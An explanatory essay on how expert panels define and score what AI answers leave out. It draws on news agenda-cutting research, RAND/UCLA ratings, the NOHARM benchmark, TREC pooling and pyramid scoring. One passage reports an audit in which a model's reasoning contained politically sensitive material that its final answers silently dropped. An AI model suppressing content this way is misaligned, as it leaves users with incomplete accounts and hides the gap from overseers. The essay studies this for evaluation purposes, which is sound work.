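# Expert Judgments of Relevance as a Standard for What AI Answers Leave Out

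## Why a charge of omission needs a standard, and why experts are asked to supply it

Expert relevance judgments are one way to decide whether an AI system's answer left out something it should have contained. A panel of experts decides which points belong in a good answer to a given question, and a checker then looks for those points in the system's answer. Missing content is harder to check for than false content, because someone can look up every statement in an answer and find them all accurate without discovering what was left out.

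A *consideration* is a fact, risk, option, argument or interest that bears on the question asked. A *relevance judgment* is an expert's decision about whether a consideration belongs in the answer. A *reference list* is the set of considerations a panel of experts settles on, often weighted by importance. It is known as a rubric in papers on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. An *omission* is a consideration missing from an answer that should contain it according to a stated standard.

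The definition needs its last few words because every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said about its subject. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Should our city cap rents?" There are decades of research on rent control, and the cities that have tried it have their own statutes, court cases and local disputes. A 400-word answer contains a small fraction of this material, and the resident would not want the rest.

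Two people who both know the subject can expect different things from the same answer. A housing economist expects it to discuss whether a rent cap discourages new building, whether landlords spend less on repairs, whether new buildings should be exempt, and whether cash help for poorer tenants would work better. A lawyer who represents tenants expects it to discuss whether the city has the legal power to impose a cap, who would enforce it, and what would stop a landlord from evicting a tenant to raise the rent for the next one. Both lists are defensible, and they barely overlap. If the answer covers construction, repairs and exemptions but never mentions eviction, the economist may find it complete. The lawyer will find a serious omission, because a cap that lapses when a tenant leaves gives the landlord a reason to get the tenant out. They have both read the answer correctly but disagree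 about what it should have contained, so rereading it will not resolve their disagreement.

Including both lists doesn't help much either. A builder, a city treasurer and a family waiting for public housing would each add more, and an answer that covered everything would be too long to use, so a standard also has to establish what can be left out.

### Absent, relevant, deliberate

Someone who complains that a chatbot "left out" eviction may mean that the answer does not mention eviction, that it should have, or that somebody arranged to leave it out. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

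Readers can usually tell whether an answer omits eviction by reading it, though some cases are borderline, such as a passing remark that some tenants "may have to move". Whether the answer should have included eviction depends on the standard, and expert judgments bear only on that question. A panel can agree unanimously that eviction belonged in the answer without knowing why it is missing.

Evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere: company documents, filter rules, or the model's own reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The auditors submitted 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error message or an empty reply. However, 11.1% of the valid answers contained none of the keywords for their topic, although the same keywords appeared in the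 model's reasoning. The material was lost somewhere between the reasoning and the answer, which nobody could have learned from the answers alone. The distance between expected and actual answers also varied with the subject, which is evidence against chance. But the figures do not show who wanted the material removed, or whether the developers intended each gap. A panel of experts on Chinese politics could have told the auditors which facts belonged in the answers, but not what happened to those facts after they appeared in the reasoning.

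### Agenda-cutting and the dispute over intent

Researchers who study the news have already examined this problem. They use the term *agenda-cutting* for keeping a relevant issue off the news agenda, removing it once it is there, or playing it down. Colistra (2018), in *Power Pressures and Pocketbook Concerns*, describes playing an issue down as burying it, for example by giving it a late slot in the bulletin or very little time. Researchers disagree about whether agenda-cutting has to be deliberate.

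The term "agenda-cutting" goes back to Mallory Wober and Barrie Gunter, who wanted a counterpart to "agenda-setting", the established name for the media's power to direct public attention by what they cover. Haarkötter (2022), in *Ausrangierte Nachrichten*, a German article on discarded news, quotes their 1988 definition, which covers events cut off from public attention because journalists judge them "non-newsworthy". The journalists need not wish to hide the events. Later authors have been stricter. For Buchmeier (2022), in *Protecting the people, or the Olympics?*, the omission must be "deliberate and intentional", because otherwise it is ordinary news selection. Buchmeier also limits the term to issues that matter socially, politically or economically and whose coverage would hurt somebody's interests or divide opinion. Haarkötter agrees that intent is required, since editors routinely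 discard topics and this becomes agenda-cutting only when they do it on purpose.

Other researchers use "agenda-cutting" more loosely. Colistra, summarising a later paper by Wober, lists small staffs, lack of space and journalists' own prejudices as causes, alongside deliberate pressure from inside or outside the newsroom. In Colistra's survey of 612 American television reporters, reported agenda-cutting was associated with pressure from staff size, owners and the need to make money. Vargo and Amazeen (2021), in *Agenda-Cutting Versus Agenda-Building*, measured agenda-cutting without considering motives. They collected 2,711 articles that 27 large corporations had paid three leading American newspapers to produce, and measured how much news coverage the same corporations received afterwards. Coverage tended to fall slightly. They call this agenda-cutting, and their measure would count it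 whether an editor had ordered it or reporters had lost interest.

The strict definition, which requires intent, has some merit because ordinary selection is common. When Haarkötter and a colleague interviewed 43 journalists, mostly from around Cologne and Bonn, the reason they heard most often for rejecting a topic was that someone else already had it or the newsroom had covered it before. But more than half of the journalists also reported outside influence on the choice of topics, at least occasionally. A definition that doesn't require intent groups both kinds of rejection together.

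But intent is very hard to prove, as Buchmeier's own case shows. Buchmeier studied NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, in March 2020, when the government still hoped to hold the Tokyo Olympics that summer. Before the postponement on March 24, NHK's main evening news gave the risk of COVID-19 within Japan an average of 8% of its time. In the days after, the share rose to 25%. The earlier reports covered 22 prefectures but almost entirely skipped Tokyo, while the later ones were nearly all about it. Yet the rate at which the virus was spreading in the capital had not changed much over the month. These figures are strong evidence that the broadcasts lacked an issue that belonged in them, because Buchmeier could compare the coverage with something outside it. Buchmeier argues that every study of agenda-cutting needs such a comparison, whether with other media or with official statistics.

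The argument that the silence was deliberate rests instead on motive and timing. NHK reportedly paid about 70% of the ¥66 billion that Japanese broadcasters spent on rights to the Games, and in early March a minister had asked it to report in a way that would foster a "correct understanding" of the country. NHK declined to comment. Buchmeier concludes that government pressure and self-censorship together probably explain the silence. That conclusion is reasonable, but it remains an inference, even in a case with unusually good data and an abrupt change on a known date.

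A chatbot that many people consult raises the same concern as a national broadcaster. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) groups language models with search engines and social media companies as gatekeepers that shape what the public knows and discusses. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds that small biases compound across millions of readers, and that a selective caveat may be defensible in any one answer while the pattern shows only across many. Omissions are also harder to notice when answers are private. Everyone in Japan could watch the same bulletin and notice that Tokyo was missing, whereas a resident who asks a chatbot about rent caps never sees the answers their neighbours get. If the chatbot leaves eviction out of most of its answers on the subject, many people will go into a local debate without having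 heard of the problem. The effect is the same whether a developer planned the omission or the model learned it from its training data.

For AI answers, then, there is good reason to leave intent out of the definition. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) did so in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of how 14 models describe political figures. They use the word "censorship" for silent omissions as well as refusals, and explain in a footnote that it need not be deliberate, since intent is often impossible to assess. But in Buchmeier's definition, intent separates agenda-cutting from the discarding that every editor does every day. Without intent, only relevance can distinguish the two, so much depends on who decides what is relevant.

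### Why experts

Noels and colleagues say they had no independent ground truth for what a model should mention, so they used other models' answers instead. If a large enough share of the models reported, say, a politician's part in a war crime, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. A published overview or the research literature can also serve as the standard. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a language model is instructed to look for information that "medical literature would recommend including". Another option is to ask the people who posed the question what they wanted to know.

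Each of these has merits, but comparison with other models will not reveal a gap that they all share, and the literature may have little on a question about one particular city. Relying on the asker is a more serious problem, because people usually ask for advice on subjects they do not know, and so cannot tell what is missing from the answer. A tenant who has never heard that some rent caps lapse between tenancies will not notice that the chatbot failed to mention it. The tenant may be satisfied, and a user satisfaction survey would then record the answer as good.

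*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) observes that people who handle their own legal cases may not understand which facts matter and may therefore leave them out of the prompt. A competent lawyer would ask for those facts. The paper cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which language models silently assumed values for the missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Such an answer looks complete to an asker who does not know that a fact was needed.

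An expert reading the same exchange may notice the gap. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes experts' assessments of AI answers about research papers. One question was about the difficulty of modelling many items of a certain type of data. The system gave on-topic remarks about computational efficiency and complexity but missed the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially and the other difficulties follow from this. A reader who did not know the paper would probably have accepted the reply. The study found similar answers that seemed plausible but were unusable in practice. When 10 experts gave their assessments without being told what to look for, all 10 brought up some form of incompleteness. The sample is small, and the finding shows that experts notice gaps but not that they would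 all notice the same ones.

Omissions can have worse consequences than a misunderstood paper. They make up most of the severe errors in AI models' medical advice, and a patient who never hears of a warning sign has no reason to ask about it. Experts can be wrong, and their consensus can keep an issue from being noticed. But they are the most likely to know what an answer should have included when a lay reader can't tell that anything is missing.

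Critics of the news have used panels for years. The Initiative Nachrichtenaufklärung in Germany and Project Censored in the United States each publish an annual list of issues that the media neglected. Haarkötter writes that research teams search press databases and archives, and juries of scholars and journalists vote on the results, with importance to society among the criteria. In 2022 the German list put the gradual abolition of free schoolbooks first. Helge Fuhst, head of the television news programme *Tagesthemen*, conceded in a radio interview that the topic was highly relevant and that the programme had not covered it. Fuhst said it was painful to have to drop topics every day but did not concede that the omission was deliberate, and the jury's vote had no bearing on that question.

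The procedure AI researchers use comes more directly from the testing of search engines. In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at Cranfield, in England, assembled about 1,400 research papers, most of them on aeronautics, and a set of questions from working researchers, who judged which papers were relevant to their own questions. Cleverdon's team could then score any indexing system by the share of the relevant papers it found, a measure called recall. The relevant papers that a system failed to return were, in effect, its omissions. Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run yearly tests on the same principle, with far larger collections and hired assessors as the judges.

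Panels that judge AI answers have adopted the principle, but they lack the fixed collection that the Cranfield researchers had. People who judge a search engine's results can read the collection it draws on. No such collection exists for the considerations that bear on a rent cap, so somebody has to think of eviction before an expert can decide whether it belongs in the answer.

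## How experts are asked what an answer should contain

Researchers use three procedures to ask experts what an answer should contain. An expert can think of a consideration such as eviction without prompting, recognise it on a list that someone else prepared, or notice while reading the chatbot's answer that it is missing. The consideration first comes from a different source in each procedure, so each finds some omissions and misses others.

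### Listing considerations before seeing an answer

In the simplest procedure, experts write the list themselves, as lawyers and finance professionals did for the benchmark PRBench. If they see only the question, no AI answer can influence what they include.

A group can do this with the nominal group technique, described in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001). The participants meet, and each writes down every idea they have on the subject. A moderator asks each person in turn for the most important idea on their list and keeps going round the table until all the ideas have been collected. The group discusses them, and then each member ranks or rates them alone. In a meeting on rent caps, the tenants' lawyer would probably start with eviction and the economist with construction. Neither could keep the other's ideas off the list, because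 the moderator collects them all before anyone rates them.

A list made this way does not depend on the systems being tested. If eviction is missing from every chatbot's answer, it is still on the lawyer's list, and all the chatbots lose marks. The procedure also suits questions about a particular city, because a local lawyer may know of an ordinance that no model's answer includes.

Its weakness is that experts have to remember everything unaided. They may forget a point or think it too obvious to write down, and the finished list doesn't show which happened. Medical notes give some idea of how much can go missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes from two public collections, which researchers use as model notes for recorded consultations, with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered,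 with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones.

This was a strict test, since a clinician may keep a note short on purpose, and writing a note differs from listing what an answer should contain. But the missing facts had all come up in the conversation. Experts who list considerations about rent caps have no transcript to work from, so they would probably not do better.

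### Rating a prepared pool

Experts can also rate a candidate pool, a set of possible considerations prepared for them. Recognising a relevant point is easier than recalling it, so a housing economist who would never have listed eviction may still give it a high score when they see it.

The best-known method of this kind is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure whether doctors were performing certain procedures too often or too rarely. Clinical trials often did not exist or did not cover the kind of patient a doctor had to treat, so the developers combined the published evidence with the judgment of a panel. They called a procedure appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeded its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

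Researchers begin by reviewing the literature, which takes at least six months if they have no earlier review to build on. Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write a list of specific situations for the panel to rate. One item on a list about heart surgery describes a patient with disease in two coronary arteries, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Past lists ranged from about 200 items to more than 3,000, and Fitch and colleagues consider anything above 2,000 difficult to manage.

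Each panellist rates every item from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 is ambiguous, because it can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot tell. The panel's median then places the item in one of three bands:

- 1 to 3: inappropriate
- 4 to 6: uncertain
- 7 to 9: appropriate

The exception is an item the panel disagrees about, which counts as uncertain whatever its median. Researchers have defined disagreement in several ways. Under a common rule, a panel of eight to ten members disagrees when at least three rate an item 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. Suppose nine panellists give 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which would normally make the item appropriate. But three panellists think the procedure does more harm than good, an objection that a majority vote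 would have hidden, so the method classes the item as uncertain.

Panellists rate every item twice, the first time at home and without contact with each other. They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, and each receives a sheet showing their own scores alongside the whole panel's scores for every item. They discuss the items they disagree about, then individually rate them all again. Nobody presses them to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from scores that differ because somebody was tired or misread the item. Panellists can also change the list of items at this stage, which matters a good deal for omissions.

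A high score for appropriateness does not mean that leaving an item out would be a mistake, so the method has a further round in which the panel rates the necessity of only those items it has already found appropriate. A procedure is necessary if not offering it would be improper care and it has a reasonable chance of bringing the patient a benefit that is not small. Panellists again use a scale of 1 to 9, and an item needs a median of at least 7 without disagreement to count as necessary. Similarly, in an answer about rent caps, a paragraph on how other cities set theirs might be appropriate, but few people would fault the answer for leaving it out. Judging that an answer has omitted something therefore requires a list of what it must contain, which is usually much shorter than the list of what it could usefully contain.

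### NOHARM

The medical benchmark NOHARM uses a version of the RAND/UCLA scale to judge AI advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues substantially revised *First, do NOHARM* (2025) in 2026, and the figures here come from the revision.

The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the records. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 such exchanges at Stanford Health Care. Three physicians picked 149 candidates and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case and the accompanying advice, and a case entered the benchmark only if all of its reviewers independently approved both. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

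Wu and colleagues built the pool by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations for every case, so that it would include harmful actions. The models produced 17,278 options, a median of 179 per case. Many were duplicates, such as two wordings of an order for an HIV test. A physician merged these with the help of two language models, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Physicians also checked that each remaining option was medically plausible.

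Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing one another's scores. If an option scores 7 or more, an answer should recommend it, and leaving it out is an error of omission. If it scores 3 or less, recommending it is an error of commission. Neither recommending nor leaving out an option that scores 4 to 6 counts as an error. Errors are more severe the further the score is from the middle of the scale, so leaving out an option is a mild error if it scored 7, a moderate one at 8 and a severe one at 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops by one level.

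NOHARM therefore has no separate vote on necessity, and uses one score for both whether an action is a good idea and how much harm omitting it could do. A single score is easy to defend for an action that three physicians all rated 9, but harder to defend for one they all rated 7, because an action can be mildly beneficial without every competent doctor recommending it. Wu and colleagues also don't describe a meeting where the physicians discussed their scores, so misreadings that a RAND/UCLA panel might have corrected could remain.

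The physicians still agreed closely on the options classed as appropriate or inappropriate. Wu and colleagues call three ratings concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart, and 95.5% of these options were concordant. For 84%, the scores were identical or one physician differed from the other two by a single point. These figures are good evidence that physicians agree about clear cases, but they exclude the options classed as uncertain, where disputes are most likely. For example, ratings of 2, 5 and 9 have a median of 5, so classifying by median would label the option uncertain and leave it out of the count. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 also count as concordant, even though individually they range from a mild omission to a severe one.

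The main results cover 20 language models and 4 AI tools built for clinicians, which search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. For comparison, giving no advice at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Some of this reflects how much the benchmark requires. The automated grader was strict, and often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task. General-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for complete advice. But neither strict grading nor a vague prompt accounts for an omission that three physicians independently thought could cause severe harm. There is good evidence that missing advice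 is a bigger danger than bad advice in these cases, at least for readers who treat the answer as a full consultation.

### What is not in the pool

Assessors cannot read every page in a modern collection, so people who test search engines have worked with incomplete pools for decades. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, explain that organisers usually run a varied set of search systems, pool the results, have assessors judge only those, and assume that everything outside the pool is irrelevant.

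The assumption saves a great deal of work but is sometimes false. If a new system finds a relevant page that none of the earlier ones returned, it gets no credit, so the systems that contributed to the pool may have an unfair advantage. With a large enough collection, this can make a test invalid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology discourages using one of its collections, from 2021, because the number of documents had grown so much that the pool was biased. The institute and participants doubted that the collection could still measure recall, the figure a study of omissions needs.

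The problem is worse for considerations because they are not drawn from a fixed collection. If nobody proposed a consideration, there is no record that it is missing, and hiring more experts to rate the same pool will not reveal it.

NOHARM tests language models against a pool of options that language models also proposed, so its results don't reveal omissions that all the models share. If all eight models that proposed options overlook a rare drug interaction, the physicians never rate it, and no tested system loses marks for leaving it out. A system that mentions it gains nothing, because the score counts only recommendations that match an option in the pool.

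The physicians who rated the options could have fixed this if they had been allowed to add their own, but Wu and colleagues describe no way for them to do so. Raters could mark options as linked, for instance as equivalent alternatives or as actions that depend on one another. Specialists had earlier reviewed the advice attached to each case, and in 61% of cases they made small changes to it, such as adding a test, or filled in missing details about the patient. The paper does not say that these corrected recommendations were added to the pool, whose options it traces to the eight models.

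Wu and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models generated the options, and that this could favour models of the same kind. They reply that several specialist clinical tools still outscored the general-purpose models. This is a fair answer to the worry about favouritism, but it does not rule out shared gaps, because a gap common to every system would make all the scores too high without changing the ranking.

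Indirect evidence suggests that doctors would have added something to the pool. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for the same cases, some with the help of a chatbot. The physicians often left out good advice that the chatbot had given them. But if they had added all of it to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the chatbot as they had used it. The physicians and the chatbot were evidently leaving out different things, so a pool drawn from both should be more complete than a pool drawn from either. Specialists could help measure the gap by going through the study's 606 written plans and counting the sound recommendations that match no option in the pool.

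Using a variety of models also helps, though less. Wu and colleagues found that advice improved more when models from different companies reviewed one another's work than when models from one company reviewed their own. This suggests that models from different companies share only some of their errors. The eight models behind the pool came from four companies, but four of the models were OpenAI's.

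### Reading the answer and saying what is missing

In the third procedure, which needs no list, experts read what the AI wrote and say what it should have included. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how this works. In that study of AI answers about research papers, all 10 experts raised incompleteness unprompted.

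Each expert chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. A system built on a small open model answered the questions, and the experts read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud. They first commented on whatever they noticed, then went through a checklist of error types that the researchers had drawn up from an earlier round with other scientists.

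Without the checklist, eight of the ten said an answer had missed the main point of a paper, and eight said an answer had the general idea but lacked necessary detail. In a subtle example from the earlier round, a scientist asked how the team behind one paper tested its microphones before using them. The system correctly named four measurements but left out the calibration settings, equipment and test conditions, without which the measurements mean little.

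With the checklist, the experts then found a few omissions they had missed. One expert noticed an event missing from a timeline, which nobody had mentioned before, and two noticed that an answer had ignored an entire paper. The checklist helped far more with invented citations. Only one expert had noticed false citation details unprompted, but eight found some with the checklist. Experts apparently look for gaps in content without being asked but do not think to check references.

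Reading the answer works better than the other two procedures for finding considerations that matter only because of something the answer says. For example, if a chatbot recommends a rent cap with an exemption for new buildings, it should also say how long a building counts as new. An expert who writes a list in advance has no reason to include this, and a general pool on rent control may not contain it, but an expert who reads the recommendation can notice that it is missing.

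The experts in this study were unusually well placed to notice omissions because they had written the papers. One worried that users who did not know a paper closely would never realise that an answer had skipped part of it. An expert who knows the field but not the source might miss the omission too. The study shows that experts noticed omissions, but it had no complete record of what each answer lacked, so it cannot show how many they missed.

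### Whether people notice what is missing

An experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gives reason for doubt. It used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers and other problem solvers use to trace the cause of a failure, in this case a car that fails to start. The main branches were causes such as a flat battery or a defective fuel system, and the last was "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree and others saw a version with several branches removed. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch.

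Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who see the full tree attribute 40 failures to the starter, the ignition and vandalism, and 5 to "all other problems". If the experimenters remove those three branches, "all other problems" should rise to 45, because it now has to include the 40 failures. In the experiments, people moved too few failures to that branch. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that they were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out, and this was true of experienced garage mechanics as well as college students. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave the ignition too little weight when the tree didn't show it.

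Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish between three possible explanations. People may not think of causes that are missing from the tree. They may also be unsure where a missing cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust the tree to include everything important. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Experts who have trouble recalling causes need time to think before seeing the list, while those who trust the list too much need a warning that it is incomplete.

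All three could affect an expert who rates a pool of 42 options. The pool looks thorough, and a blank line for "anything else" resembles the branch that the mechanics underestimated. Just letting experts add items is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The experiments also matter for how researchers should merge duplicates. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged the cause it described to be more important. If a pool on rent caps lists lost construction, fewer new flats and developers leaving the city as separate items, experts may judge supply to be more important than eviction, which appears once. The person who condenses a pool, as NOHARM's physician did, can therefore affect the result without adding or removing any ideas.

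More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing material with planted errors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. The experimenters knew what they had removed, so they could count the omissions the physicians missed, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues could not do. Fox and colleagues found that language models notice omissions hardly better than chance, and they take the physicians' results to mean that difficulty with omissions is a weakness of machine judges rather than of reviewing in general.

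The two findings are compatible. The physicians were reviewing material for mistakes, whereas the mechanics were dividing breakdowns among causes, and looking for mistakes probably makes people more alert to gaps. Reviewers could also catch both kinds of error at equal rates while missing most of them. An experimenter can remove only facts that somebody has already thought of, so the physicians' performance is reassuring about familiar facts that drop out of a text, but much less so about considerations that never occurred to anyone.

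### Which procedure suits which purpose

A rated pool is the best of the three methods for comparing many AI systems. Every system is graded against the same list, and once the experts have finished, a grader can apply that list to any number of answers. NOHARM has 100 cases and 1,000 variants of them, which differ in details that should not affect the advice. Running 20 models on all the cases and variants produces 22,000 answers, which no panel could read. Even if a panel could, its standard would change from answer to answer, because each one draws the reader's attention to different things.

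When somebody is about to rely on a single answer, an expert should read it. A city council that plans to circulate a chatbot's briefing on rent caps needs a lawyer's comments rather than a score. The lawyer could point out that the briefing never mentions eviction, and perhaps that its advice on new buildings raises a question it fails to answer. The lawyer will probably do this better after listing the main points before reading, since the fault-tree experiments suggest that people easily underrate a missing subject once they have seen a plausible document.

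If the aim is to find out what AI systems as a group leave out, experts have to list what an answer should contain before they see anything a model has written. This is slower, and the lists will have gaps, but those gaps are less likely to match the models' own.

A study with enough money can combine the procedures, but the order matters. Experts should list considerations first. The researchers can then add suggestions from several companies' models, merge the duplicates, and have the panel rate the whole pool and vote separately on what an answer must contain. The pool should stay open during testing. If a chatbot raises a sensible point that is not on the list, the panel can rate it and the researchers can rescore the earlier answers, so that the chatbot gets credit for the point and those that left it out are marked down.

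## How separate judgments become one list and an omission score

When several experts each list what an answer should contain, someone has to combine the lists, and the rule for combining them can completely change the verdict on the answer. Suppose five people each list the considerations that belong in an answer about capping rents, and a researcher then checks a chatbot's answer against their lists.

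| Consideration | Who named it | Mentions | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer new homes | All five | 5 | Yes |
| Less spending on repairs | Economist, builder, treasurer, housing officer | 4 | Yes |
| Evictions to raise the rent | Treasurer, housing officer, lawyer | 3 | No |
| Exemption for new buildings | Economist, builder | 2 | Yes |
| The city's legal power to impose a cap | Housing officer, lawyer | 2 | No |
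| Cash help for poorer tenants | Economist | 1 | Yes |
| Who enforces the cap | Lawyer | 1 | No |
| Lost property-tax revenue | Treasurer | 1 | No |

Coverage is the share of the reference list that the answer contains, and it depends on how the researcher combines the experts' judgments. If the list includes everything that any expert named, the answer contains four of eight considerations, or 50%. If it includes only what a majority named, the answer contains two of three, or 67%. If it includes only what every expert named, the list has one consideration, which the answer contains, so coverage is 100%. The researcher can also weight each consideration by its number of mentions, which gives 12 out of 19, or 63%.

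Keeping every item that any expert lists preserves points that only one expert knows to raise. For example, only the lawyer asked who would enforce the cap, which is a good question. But the rule also lets in every expert's pet subject, and adding experts can only lengthen the list. Later additions are likely to be obscure, so the same answer will probably score lower with ten experts than with five.

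Requiring unanimity has the opposite problem, because it leaves too much off the list. If each expert has an 80% chance of naming a consideration, and they choose independently, all five will name it 33% of the time and all ten only 11% of the time. With a large enough panel, almost no omission would count against an answer. Unanimity makes sense for judging serious errors, which is why NOHARM requires it before counting an error as severe.

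A majority rule is less sensitive to the size of the panel, but a single mention can decide whether an item counts in full or not at all. Eviction has three mentions and counts in full, while the city's legal power has two and is left out. The rule also drops whatever only a minority cares about, which matters politically as well as statistically.

Experts forget things when they write lists unaided, so an expert who leaves an item out may have forgotten it rather than judged it irrelevant. Majority and unanimity rules therefore work better when experts vote on each item in a finished pool, because a "no" vote shows that the expert considered the item and rejected it.

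The rule can also change how systems rank in real tests. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, describe seven systems they entered in TREC, the yearly tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On one set of 17 topics, one system's reports contained 79.0% of the essential items and another's contained 85.3%. When optional items counted as much as essential ones, the first system scored 86.1% and the second 82.1%. With so few topics, gaps of this size could be chance, but the order reversed without any change to the reports.

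### The pyramid method

The best-known way of weighting facts by how many people mention them comes from research on automatic summaries. People who summarise the same news articles choose different facts, so no single summary can serve as the model. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, split several summaries of the same articles into units of meaning no longer than a clause. They matched units that meant the same thing in different words and weighted each unit by the number of writers who included it. In one set about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that fact had a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that fact had a weight of 3. The method is called the "pyramid" because a few facts have high weights and many have low ones.

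A summary's score is D / Max, where D is the total weight of the units in the summary and Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. A unit that no writer included has a weight of zero. For the rent answer, D is 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12. The highest possible total for four considerations is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14, so the score is 12/14, or 86%. The answer falls two short of the maximum because it includes cash help, which one expert named, instead of eviction, which three named.

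This is much higher than the 63% above because dividing by 19 compares the answer with one that contains every item. By that measure, even the best four-item answer would score only 74%. The pyramid score allows for limited space, but it overrates very short answers. A chatbot that mentioned only lost construction would score 5/5, or 100%.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) offers a second version that corrects this by calculating Max for a summary with as many units as the human writers used on average. The rent experts named an average of 3.8 considerations each, or about four, so the one-point answer now scores 5/14, or 36%, while the fuller answer keeps its 86%. This version suits a study of omissions better because it scores the chatbot against about as many considerations as a typical expert named. In a 2005 evaluation of summarising systems, it also separated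 the systems more clearly and was less affected when people made mistakes matching the units.

Both versions treat popularity as importance. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the writers are equally capable. If only one panellist knows local law, even a decisive legal point will have a weight of 1.

The weights are also unreliable when few people supply them. When one writer's summary was the standard, another summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on which writer was chosen. Nenkova and Passonneau estimated that using one writer gave a 35% chance of misjudging how two summaries compared, and using five gave a 10% chance, taking the result from nine writers as correct. Most of the errors with five writers were failures to detect a difference. A small panel can also make a central omission look minor. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against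 three writers and 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts, including the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific, that had fairly low weights in the smaller group and high weights in the larger one.

### Vital and okay

Tests of question-answering systems use a simpler scheme. In a pilot study described in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003), assessors listed the facts relevant to each question, called nuggets, and marked as "vital" those that a good answer must contain. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor marked Reeve's acting, accident and treatment as vital, but not his autobiography. Later papers call the remaining nuggets "okay". Coverage counts only the vital nuggets, so leaving out an okay one does not count as an omission. This resembles the RAND/UCLA panels' distinction between necessary and appropriate care.

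The labels returned in 2024, when TREC began testing AI systems that search documents before they write. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the main score as the number of vital nuggets an answer fully supports, divided by the number of vital nuggets on the list. Partial support gets no credit, so an answer about rent that says only that some tenants "may have to move" gets none for eviction. NOHARM, by contrast, gives half credit for a point that an answer partly addresses.

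A short list of essentials makes scores erratic. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, describe a question about the F-16 fighter whose only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. An otherwise excellent answer without that date scored zero. In the 2005 test, 21 of 75 questions had only one or two vital nuggets, and on 44 questions the median score was zero. The problem persisted in 2026, when two topics in one batch of 25 had no vital nuggets, so even a perfect system could not score above 92%.

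Lin and Demner-Fushman addressed this by having several people label the same list and weighting each nugget by how many called it vital. They recruited nine more assessors and found that system rankings based on the combined labels matched each individual's rankings better than the official rankings did. Adding a second assessor brought a clear improvement, but further assessors brought no significant gain.

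This seems to conflict with the finding that summaries need four or five writers, but the tasks were different. Lin and Demner-Fushman's assessors labelled an existing list, and the rankings averaged results over at least 50 questions, so differences between assessors largely cancelled out. The summary writers chose the items themselves, and the comparison was between two summaries of the same articles. A claim that one particular answer left out eviction is more like the summary task, and two experts are probably too few to support it.

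Splitting one consideration into several entries can sway experts' ratings and also changes the score. If the rent list had three entries about lost construction, each with five mentions, and the answer included all three, weighted coverage would rise from 63% to 76%. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes one solution. The organisers grouped nuggets under sub-questions and counted a sub-question as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of its nuggets. Repeated entries under a sub-question then don't raise the score, but an answer can get full credit for a sub-question by making only its least important point.

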